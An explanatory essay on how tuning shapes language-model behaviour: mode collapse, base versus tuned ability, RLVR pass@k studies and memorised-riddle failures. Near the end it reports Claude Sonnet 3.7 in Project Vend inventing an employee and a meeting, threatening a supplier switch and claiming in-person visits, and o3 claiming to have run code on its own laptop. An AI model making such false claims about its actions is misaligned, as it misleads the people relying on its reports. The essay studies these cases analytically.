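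### How the mistake spread

In January 2022, OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its paid service and described RLHF as their core technique. It added in a footnote that the models customers could use came from a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. Janus found this footnote only on the day of the correction. Anyone who read only the main text would reasonably have concluded that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

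Janus couldn't remember how that conclusion had become an assumption. For months, janus had told dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", including some who seemed likely to know better, and none of them objected. In hindsight, janus suspected that the lack of objections had seemed like confirmation. Other people were making the same claim on Twitter and LessWrong, which made it look well established, although much of this agreement may have come from the same announcement. The post then brought the claim to more people, and janus apologised for helping to spread it.

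A model that was 99 per cent sure of an arbitrary phrase looked like a product of reinforcement learning, because pre-training penalises unjustified confidence and reinforcement learning is known for reducing variety. The attractors strengthened this impression, since they looked like the result of training that scored texts by where they ended up.

But SFT rewards calibration only with respect to its own training data. If those data contain only answers that raters loved, a model that fits them perfectly will be narrow too. Let $q$ be the distribution of answers before selection. Perfect SFT on the top-rated ones produces

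$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\; P(\text{top rating} \mid x, y)$$

This has the same form as the optimum of RLHF, with the chance of a top rating in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose hedged and direct answers start out equally likely, and raters give the top score to 40 per cent of hedged answers but only 10 per cent of direct ones. The trained model hedges 80 per cent of the time. If developers repeat the sampling, selection and training with that model, the share rises to 94 per cent, and after a third round to 98.5 per cent. One round of selection usually changes a model less than RLHF with a small β does, but repeated rounds can produce similar confidence without any reinforcement learning algorithm.

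So the overconfidence was real evidence that something had narrowed the model, but it did little to show which method was responsible. Janus similarly wrote that having only partial information had been a reason to keep more possibilities open.

The correction didn't rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse. Janus had already described two cases in which developers over-optimised a model against a learned reward. In one, an OpenAI summariser wrote every summary to the same template, with recurring spelling mistakes. In the other, which janus had heard about from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model rewarded for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party, and once ended a story to begin an unrelated one with a wedding in it. These cases show that optimising against a learned reward can cause collapse, but they are too extreme to show how much collapse an ordinary RLHF run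 causes.

### The 2023 follow-up

After OpenAI released text-davinci-003, researchers could study a model that had actually been trained with RLHF. In March 2023, Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post comparing code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

The Conjecture team measured the entropy of the next token when each model was about to give a random number:

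$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. An even choice among the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If 97 takes half the probability and the other numbers share the rest equally, the entropy drops to 4.32 bits. OpenAI's interface reported only some of the probabilities, so the team calculated upper limits for the part it couldn't see.

On janus's original prompt, the RLHF model didn't collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The team conceded this result was weaker than it had hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number.

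This is good evidence that not every RLHF model fixates on 97, but much weaker evidence about tuning in general. Two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 could give fairly even probabilities in a Python session. The team agreed that text-davinci-002 had collapsed on the two prompts that resembled ordinary requests.

The team also tried the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci, and the lawyer left in six of ten continuations. Some of what janus attributed to tuning may have come from the prompt. However, the team sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any base model repetitive, and three of the other continuations got stuck in loops. Davinci also wasn't the right base model for the comparison.

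The team argued that RLHF might cause less collapse than SFT because the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy near that of its reference model. But a weak penalty still allows a very narrow output distribution, and if the reference model has itself been through SFT, staying close to it preserves any narrowing from that stage.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern disputed that the RLHF model was more varied. In Gwern's experience, davinci was the most diverse, followed by text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003. When Gwern experimented with waka, a type of Japanese verse, text-davinci-002 readily changed topic and form, but several hours with text-davinci-003 produced no usable poem. Gwern could easily override text-davinci-002's bland defaults with a few examples, but found text-davinci-003's hard to change.

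Gwern suggested that the entropy of the next token was the wrong thing to measure. Christiano's wedding stories could have varied greatly in wording and still all ended in a wedding. If two models each choose between two equally likely words at every step, both have an entropy of one bit per token, even if one chooses between synonyms and the other between words that change the plot. Gwern proposed comparing longer passages, or using embeddings to compare their meanings. The follow-up's author had tried embeddings but got no further, because OpenAI's placed similar texts far apart.

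*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, supports the distinction. It measured the variety of a model's token predictions separately from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Text-davinci-003 could therefore have been both less fixated on one number and more monotonous in its poems.

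Gwern's ranking still rests on personal use, mostly for poetry, and such impressions can change. In the same discussion, Gwern first wrote that GPT-4's default poems were poor but that prompting could easily produce better ones. Gwern later called this optimism misplaced, but was unsure whether OpenAI's updates had ruined the poetry or the first impression had been too generous.

### Where the rated samples came from

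Even the corrected explanation is uncertain, because FeedME's training data included outputs from other models. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, said when asked that these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and already used the stock phrases, SFT may only have copied behaviour that RLHF had shaped. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so this remains a possibility.

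The Conjecture team argued against it because text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, didn't collapse onto 97. But text-davinci-003 is a later model, so its outputs are weak evidence of what its predecessors wrote.

A difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could thus have come from the newer pre-training run, the human demonstrations, the selection of top-rated outputs, or habits of the models that wrote those outputs. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either, since OpenAI may have used different data for each. That would require comparing an SFT model with the same model after RLHF, and OpenAI never offered such a pair from this series. Researchers can now compare training stages using open checkpoints like those of Olmo 3, though Karouzos and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier studies still tended to blame a method without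 separating its effect from that of the training data.

Gwern's later overview, *Generative AI mode collapse*, attributes the loss of variety to post-training "like RLHF or instruction-tuning". The evidence from text-davinci-002 doesn't support a much more specific claim.

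## Mistaking a tuned model's habits for the limits of language models

Janus was wrong about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, but did look to tuning for the cause of its odd behaviour. A more common mistake is to see an assistant do something badly and conclude that language models can't do it, without considering the effect of tuning. Critics have reasoned this way about free verse and fiction, and an early example concerned the shapes of letters.

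### What a failed attempt shows

When a model fails, we know only that it failed this time, with this prompt. Gwern states the rule in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*: "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

Let $s(x)$ be the rate at which a model succeeds with prompt $x$. A claim about what the model *can* do concerns the best rate that any reasonable prompt would achieve, and for whichever prompt $x_0$ the critic happened to try,

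$$\max_x s(x) \ge s(x_0)$$

The test therefore gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound, and taking more samples doesn't change this. After 20 failures in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate $s(x_0)$ is below 14 per cent, and after 300 that it is below 1 per cent, but these limits apply only to the prompt $x_0$. A tuned model's samples are often nearly identical, so a single habit can cause all 300 failures, and a different prompt might avoid that habit.

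People who draw this conclusion are also generalizing from one model to all language models. Tuning changes a model's weights, so even a real limit of the tuned model may not be a limit of its base model.

### Describing letters

When the prompt engineer Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to describe what letters look like, it seemed unable to. Its descriptions rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and straight or curved lines. Goodside hadn't said which version of GPT-3 this was, but janus thought the style was that of text-davinci-002. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus wondered whether a stock answer was preventing the model from using information it had about letters.

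Janus then gave text-davinci-002 a few-shot prompt in which each example described its letter in a different way and mentioned only the parts that the letter has. With this prompt, the model described letters fairly accurately. The weights hadn't changed, and a description of one letter doesn't reveal the shape of another, so the model must have supplied much of the information itself. Janus gave no success rate and only inferred which model Goodside had used. Still, the same tuned model both failed and succeeded, so the point doesn't depend on a comparison with a base model.

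Coin flips are a more recent example. When models are asked 100 times to flip a fair coin, the results are far from 50:50. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, a method presented at ICLR 2026, prompts the model to write a random string first and derive its answer from it. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, the results come close to real random sampling.

To see how this could work, suppose the model gives each character a number, adds up ten of them and calls heads if the total is odd. Even if each number is odd 70 per cent of the time, the total is odd 49.99 per cent of the time, provided the characters are independent. The prompt gives the model another way to do the task rather than revealing a hidden ability to flip coins directly, but that is enough to refute the claim that language models can't do it.

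### Poems that always rhymed

Early ChatGPT wrote fluent rhyming verse but struggled to write unrhymed verse, even when users told it not to rhyme. In 2023, Sawicki and colleagues asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman. Most of the poems rhymed and had four-line stanzas, though Whitman's verse has neither feature. When the prompt included 17 of Whitman's poems, only about a quarter of the outputs broke this pattern.

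Gwern complains that papers on computer poetry kept finding this behaviour and concluding that language models are inherently incapable of poetry. Gwern's explanation combines tuning with tokenisation. Raters may prefer rhyme, which is easy to recognise. A model that receives tokens instead of letters or sounds also has little information about whether two unfamiliar words rhyme. If so, tuning gave the model its habit of rhyming, while its restriction to memorised rhymes was a real weakness caused by tokenisation. Gwern offers no experiment that separates the two effects.

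A few examples had fixed the descriptions of letters, but 17 weren't enough to get these models to write free verse. Anyone who treated few-shot prompting as the deciding test would have concluded that the models couldn't write it.

*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month workshop in which the researchers coached GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry using only prompts. They introduced a principle, criticised its drafts and asked for revisions. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged six poems each, labelling 52 per cent of the model's poems as human, against 54 per cent of poems by established poets. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the study could have missed a real difference of 15 points. The researchers had also selected the test poems, partly to remove near-duplicates, so the readers couldn't see how much the model repeated itself.

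The workshop failed to produce rhyme and metre. Tohar and colleagues suggest that the cause is next-word prediction, which they contrast with the planning that rhyme requires. This is the same mistake in reverse, because the ChatGPT models also write one token at a time, and their English quatrains rhymed almost every time. The way the tokeniser splits Hebrew words, or a shortage of rhymed Hebrew verse in the training data, could explain the failure equally well.

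Newer models still write unconvincing poems by default. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one poem by a person, one that GPT-5.2 wrote by default and one that it wrote with guidance on form. A poem earned two points for first place and one for second. The default poems averaged 26.2 points per judge, the guided poems 45.0 and the human poems 48.8.

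By 2026 it was clear that language models can write free verse that passes for human, but that a default request is a poor way to get it. Verse that passes for human isn't necessarily good, however. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the newest models.

### Judgements of machine fiction

Gwern's essay is mainly about writers who judge machine fiction by what chat assistants produce. Gwern agrees that the prose is awful, with its punchy lines and relentless contrasts, but argues that this is because the models were deliberately tuned to be boring, and that judging models by this output can show only the minimum they are capable of.

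Gwern then goes further than the lower-bound argument allows, inferring that if a model writes no worse than a hack after all that tuning, the base model must be much better. This doesn't follow, because a tuned model's hackneyed story could come from a brilliant base model or from one that writes worse, since tuning may have removed incoherence along with originality. Gwern also cites GPT-3 stories from June 2020 that still read well, and the large difference in behaviour between GPT-4's base and tuned models. This evidence is suggestive, but a good story doesn't show how many bad ones the model wrote.

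For *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 1,458 stories from each of three tuned OpenAI models, varying the audience, the type of story, and the author's gender, education, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was the most repetitive, and characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing whoever the author was meant to be. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as different authors. The stories show a strong default, but Hamilton tested no base model and worded the request in only two ways. Verbalized Sampling later got much more varied stories from newer tuned models by changing only the request.

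Neither work can show how well models write fiction in late 2026, because Hamilton's newest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gwern was writing about ChatGPT and GPT-4. A fair test would need blind comparisons like the Korean one, with current models, whole stories and prompts written by people who know how to get good writing from those models.

### Reasoning with many attempts

In mathematics and programming, software can check every answer, so researchers can measure what a model achieves over many attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

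Suppose a base model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model solves 45 per cent of the problems on average, and the base model solves 16 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model averages 86 per cent and the tuned model 50 per cent, because the base model usually solves B at least once.

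*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this crossover in multiple models. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved on a mathematics test over the course of RLVR training.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
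| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Another RLVR-trained model solved 19 of 30 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and doesn't add new ones. They saw the same pattern in coding and visual problems, although the starting models there had already had some tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, describes a similar result for Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy on one attempt rose by 2.1 points while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

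A model given many attempts at a problem may get the answer right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would solve about 64 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six AIME problems for which they reached a verdict.

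Even so, one of the two base-model solutions printed as correct contains two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model marked the attempts, and the researchers spot-checked its marking by hand. Guessing is therefore a serious problem for comparisons on mathematics, but much less so for code, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

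### When reinforcement learning adds ability

Later work has mostly asked under what conditions reinforcement learning adds something new. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a gap in the usual algorithm, GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at each problem and adjusts the model according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

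where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem 0.5 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 96 per cent of the time.

To get past this, Cai and colleagues trained models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what the models could solve, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With plain RLVR, it fell by 0.5 points. The teacher may have supplied the new ideas, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Tuning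 can add ability when the training data contain it.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models themselves on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew what the base models had already learned. Reinforcement learning didn't increase the share of these problems that the models could solve within 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, increased the share solved within 128 attempts, both for those problems and for problems with 15 to 20 steps.

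Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two methods for solving equations in an unfamiliar number system. Reinforcement learning then taught it which method to use for each problem, and accuracy on harder problems rose to at least 95 per cent. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent, and no model invented a method it had not been taught. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

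However, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained to build arithmetic expressions could also build larger ones with structures absent from training. This suggests that reinforcement learning adds abilities, if new combinations of old skills count as new abilities. There is much less evidence that it adds new methods. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

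### A few words that change the result

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could reproduce by changing a base model's output in several ways. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on 120 AIME problems.

| Model or change | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
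| Opening with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Borrowing about 4% of tokens from the tuned model | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Tuned model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

One opening word recovered 35 per cent of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, so some of the base model's apparent weakness came from how its answers began. The tuned model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word mechanically made the base model worse. Most of the gain came from choosing the right token at particular points later in the answer, so copying the tuned model's visible habits isn't enough.

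The experiment also shows a limit of an earlier result. Karan and Du had nearly matched reinforcement learning on some tasks by sampling a base model's more likely answers. On the AIME problems, their method did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token.

### Crediting base models with hidden talent

Readers who never count a bad sample against a base model can easily believe in abilities that nobody has demonstrated, especially when the samples they see have been selected. Yue and colleagues hand-picked their two printed solutions from 2,048 samples. In fiction, the selection can happen during the writing, as when janus repeatedly generated four 100-token continuations and kept one. A 2,000-token story written this way involves 20 such choices, which select one path out of about a trillion, so the story shows what the model and a skilled editor can do together.

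An unselected base-model sample is often poor. In the AIME experiment, 12 per cent of the base model's responses never reached a final answer. With 256 attempts per problem, the base and tuned models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, but this helps only someone who can pick out the correct answer. A program can do that when the answer is known or there are tests to run, but no such program exists for novels.

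Some of what tuning removes can't be recovered, at least by the model's users. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a tuned model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one set of values, and these models often couldn't answer from another when asked. A critic who says that a particular assistant can't do something may therefore be right, but it is a mistake to say the same of language models in general.

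### Telling suppressed ability from absent ability

The best evidence that a model has a suppressed ability is that it succeeds after a change too small to have taught it that ability. Janus's prompt for the letters and the word "Alright" are both changes of this kind. A prompt provides this evidence only if it doesn't contain the answer and the model succeeds well above chance. Brief training can also provide it if the model then succeeds on examples very different from those it was trained on, but the more data the training takes, the more likely the model has learned something new.

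Claims about a base model should be evaluated on all of its samples. To test Gwern's view of fiction, for instance, researchers could give readers randomly chosen stories from a base model and its tuned version, without saying which model wrote each, after putting equal effort into the prompts. They could then repeat the comparison with the best of 20 stories from each model, as chosen by an editor. If readers preferred the base model's stories only in the second comparison, its best stories would be better than the tuned model's, but its typical stories would not.

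It is harder to show that an ability is absent. If both the base and tuned models fail across many samples and very different prompts, the ability is probably missing, but this doesn't prove it. The strongest evidence comes from controlling what a model sees in pre-training. In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how often their models encountered arithmetic problems in a second kind of story setting. When that setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't extend the models' skills to it. When it made up 1 per cent, reinforcement learning could extend them even to problems with 20 steps, although the examples in that setting included only the simplest problems.

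## Pre-training habits that survive tuning, and how they are misread

Critics who concluded that language models can't write unrhymed verse were probably seeing a habit that tuning had added. People also make the opposite mistake with *carried-over habits*, which are behaviours that a model learned in pre-training and that still appear after tuning. When one appears in an assistant's answer, they mistake it for a flaw in the model's reasoning or a belief it holds about itself.

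### How a habit survives

Post-training consists mostly of conversations between a user and an assistant, so it may change little about how a model continues other kinds of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat template. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the settings of a Python notebook, as if the request were a line in a file.

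The template doesn't always prevent this. When a user sent only "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python. Programmers use that placeholder in code that calls Anthropic's models, so the message looked more like part of a program than a question.

Some effects of tuning also appear outside chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document on making anthrax, without the chat template, it always changed the subject.

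A habit can also survive in ordinary conversations if it usually gives the right answer. Under GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, a model learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. This happens when it answers a famous riddle correctly from memory every time. Only an altered riddle, where the remembered answer is wrong at least some of the time, would weaken the habit.

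### The surgeon riddle

In the original riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." How is this possible? The surgeon is the boy's mother, but people miss this if they assume that surgeons are men.

In April 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick gave OpenAI's o3 a version of the surgeon riddle in which the surgeon says "can" instead of "can't", which leaves nothing to explain. o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and added that it was that simple.

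The wording closely resembles a riddle that appears many times on the web, nearly always with the same answer. Altered versions are rare, and changing one word was not enough to move o3 away from the usual continuation.

In *On Jagged AGI* (2025), Mollick pointed out that o3 could solve much harder brainteasers, and he did not conclude from its failure here that it can't really reason. He described AI's abilities as a "Jagged Frontier", superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. The term describes this unevenness but doesn't predict where failures will occur. If the cause is a habit carried over from pre-training, the failures should cluster around famous texts, and the riddle is weak evidence of how well o3 reasons when no stock answer is available. One reader noted that o3 corrected itself on a second try.

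The same reader had at first taken "can" for a typo, and a good predictor of text might do so too. The odds that a text is the standard riddle and not a deliberate variant are

$$\frac{P(\text{standard} \mid \text{wording})}{P(\text{variant} \mid \text{wording})} = \frac{P(\text{standard})}{P(\text{variant})} \times \frac{P(\text{wording} \mid \text{standard})}{P(\text{wording} \mid \text{variant})}$$

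Suppose the standard riddle is 2,000 times as common as this variant, and one writer in 200 mistypes "can't" as "can". The odds are then 10 to 1 that a riddle with "can" is a mistyped copy of the standard one, so "the boy's mother" is the right guess about what comes next.

This defence fails for another version that people tried in 2025, in which the speaker is "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". If the chance of someone typing that by accident were one in a million, the odds would be 500 to 1 in favour of a deliberate variant. Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. So the habit is partly good prediction applied in the wrong place, and partly a crude link the model has learned between most of the riddle's words and its answer, with too few altered versions in its training to correct it.

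Another assistant recognised that the surgeon was male but still answered as if the question were a trick, proposing that the boy had two fathers. It gave the obvious answer only after the user asked why the surgeon couldn't be the boy's dad.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem through Claude's system prompt, the standing text placed before each conversation. In May 2025, the prompt instructed Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before answering. Breunig (2025) explained that without this step, a model will match an altered puzzle to the common version and miss the edit. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared such prompts to warning signs because each line is a clue to something the model used to do.

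### Same logic, different words

If familiar wording causes these failures, models should do better on the same logic in unfamiliar wording. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using well-known puzzles that they had edited to make trivial. In one original, when two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some work. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. A third version keeps this easy logic but replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

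The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original | Made trivial | Trivial, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in the comparison did better in the new setting. If the setting made no difference and each model were equally likely to go up or down, that would happen about once in 512 tries. (The models answered the same questions, so their results aren't really independent.)

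It is less clear how much of the failure this explains. The new setting reduced o1's error rate only from 50 to 41 per cent. But when people read o1's solutions to the full set of 97 trivial puzzles, they found material from the original puzzle in 32 of its 39 wrong answers. This may be because a puzzle about fans switching teams still resembles the chameleon puzzle, so a model can recall the old solution even when the words change. If so, the table understates the effect of memory.

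*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, without extended reasoning, on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions with the trick removed. For example, a cowboy who rides in on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday must have a horse called Sunday, but if he rides out on Monday there is nothing to solve. The models got 84.9 per cent of the originals right and 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. To measure memory directly, the researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

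| Model | Riddles recited almost exactly (%) | Originals correct (%) | Altered versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning doesn't easily explain this, since it should hurt performance on both. The two Claude models also fit this pattern, since the smaller Haiku did worse on the originals and better on the altered versions.

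Being able to recite a riddle only modestly reduced a model's chance of solving an altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how well a model recited the original multiplied its odds of a correct answer by 0.76, which would lower its accuracy from 50 per cent to 43. About 91 per cent of the wrong answers to altered riddles involved looking for a trick, even though there were some originals that no model could recite. The models seem to have learned to look for tricks in riddles generally, as well as learning the answers to famous ones.

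People showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions correctly. The comparison somewhat favours people, because each person answered three riddles of each kind in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models received each question in a separate request.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered versions, which shows that a model can know a riddle and still answer the question as written. The two models differ in both pre-training and tuning, so we can't tell which caused the gap. None of these experiments included base models either. They show that memory of common text interferes with answering, but tuning data also contain riddles, and tuning may have strengthened the habit of answering from memory.

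### Common text and reasoning models

The riddles are one case of a wider effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that because language models are trained to predict text, they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. In one test, models had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. If a word in a common sentence had been changed before encoding, such as "thinking" to "thanking", models sometimes restored the original word.

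Training for reasoning reduced this effect but didn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the cipher task to a preview version of o1. It decoded 92 per cent of the most likely sentences and 47 per cent of the least likely. On some tasks, only the number of reasoning tokens differed. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, but it used far more tokens for the second-letter version, which people rarely ask for.

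Reasoning models also did better on Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles, and o3 did best. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompts asking for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap. Fascendini and colleagues' figures for 2026 models are for quick answers, so they probably overstate how often the same models fail when they reason first. None of the nine models is among the newest now.

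### Claude and the blue blazer

Carried-over habits may also explain some of the strange things that assistants write about themselves. In early 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on 31 March, Claude referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract in person.

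The next morning, Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting, also invented, where security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to running the shop.

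The shop's messages looked like business correspondence, which is written by people who have bodies, visit suppliers and wear ties. That is a plainer reading of the episode than Anthropic's "identity crisis", which suggests that Claude had come to believe it was human. The system prompt encouraged Claude to write like a businessperson. It called Claude the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", though one line said that it was a digital agent. Some of the messages were stock business prose. For example, Claude told its contact at Andon Labs that they had "had a productive partnership", according to Learning Library's transcript of a video about the project.

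If Claude had believed it was a person, that belief should have affected more than the wording of its emails. Claude might have stopped paying Andon Labs for physical work, or described itself as human in its private notes and calculations too. On the plain reading, we would expect the claims to appear mainly in messages that resemble human letters, and to disappear if the model received the same facts as inventory logs.

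Anthropic's account doesn't settle whether Claude believed its claims or was only continuing text that resembled business correspondence. Claude kept making the claims for hours, which may look like belief, but a text-predictor would also stay in character once its earlier messages had mentioned a contract signing. Two details are harder to explain as imitation of correspondence. The invented meeting with security appeared in Claude's internal notes, not in a letter. Claude had also been writing business messages for much longer than two days, so the resemblance doesn't explain why the trouble began on that particular afternoon. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode.

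### "Many of you"

In a second, much smaller case, o3 wrote "Many of you" while summarising a Reddit discussion for a user, as if addressing the people in the thread.

Perhaps o3 had lost track of who it was talking to. If so, it should have kept treating the user as a crowd, for instance by replying to points that only the Reddit users had made. Or perhaps the phrase came from the surrounding text, since people on Reddit often address the whole forum and o3 had just read a page of such posts. We would then expect a brief slip in tone in an otherwise normal summary, and no slip if the user had supplied the same discussion as third-person minutes.

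*Embers of Autoregression* reports a precedent for the plain reading. When GPT-4 decoded ciphers, words related to the instructions leaked into its answers. One answer began "This decryption was engineered by", though the hidden text had nothing to do with decryption. The evidence for o3 is two or three words from one conversation, so the plain reading is the better guess mainly because it assumes less.

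### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an account between reading these habits as beliefs and reading them as reflexes. Their *persona selection model* builds on the simulator view of base models. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects one of them and refines it into the assistant persona. On this account, we can ask what the assistant wants or believes, as we might ask about a character in a novel, without supposing that the network itself wants or believes anything.

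If the model builds its assistant partly from human characters, it will sometimes write as if the assistant were a person with a body, so these slips can be evidence of how the model builds the assistant. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also cite reports that o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

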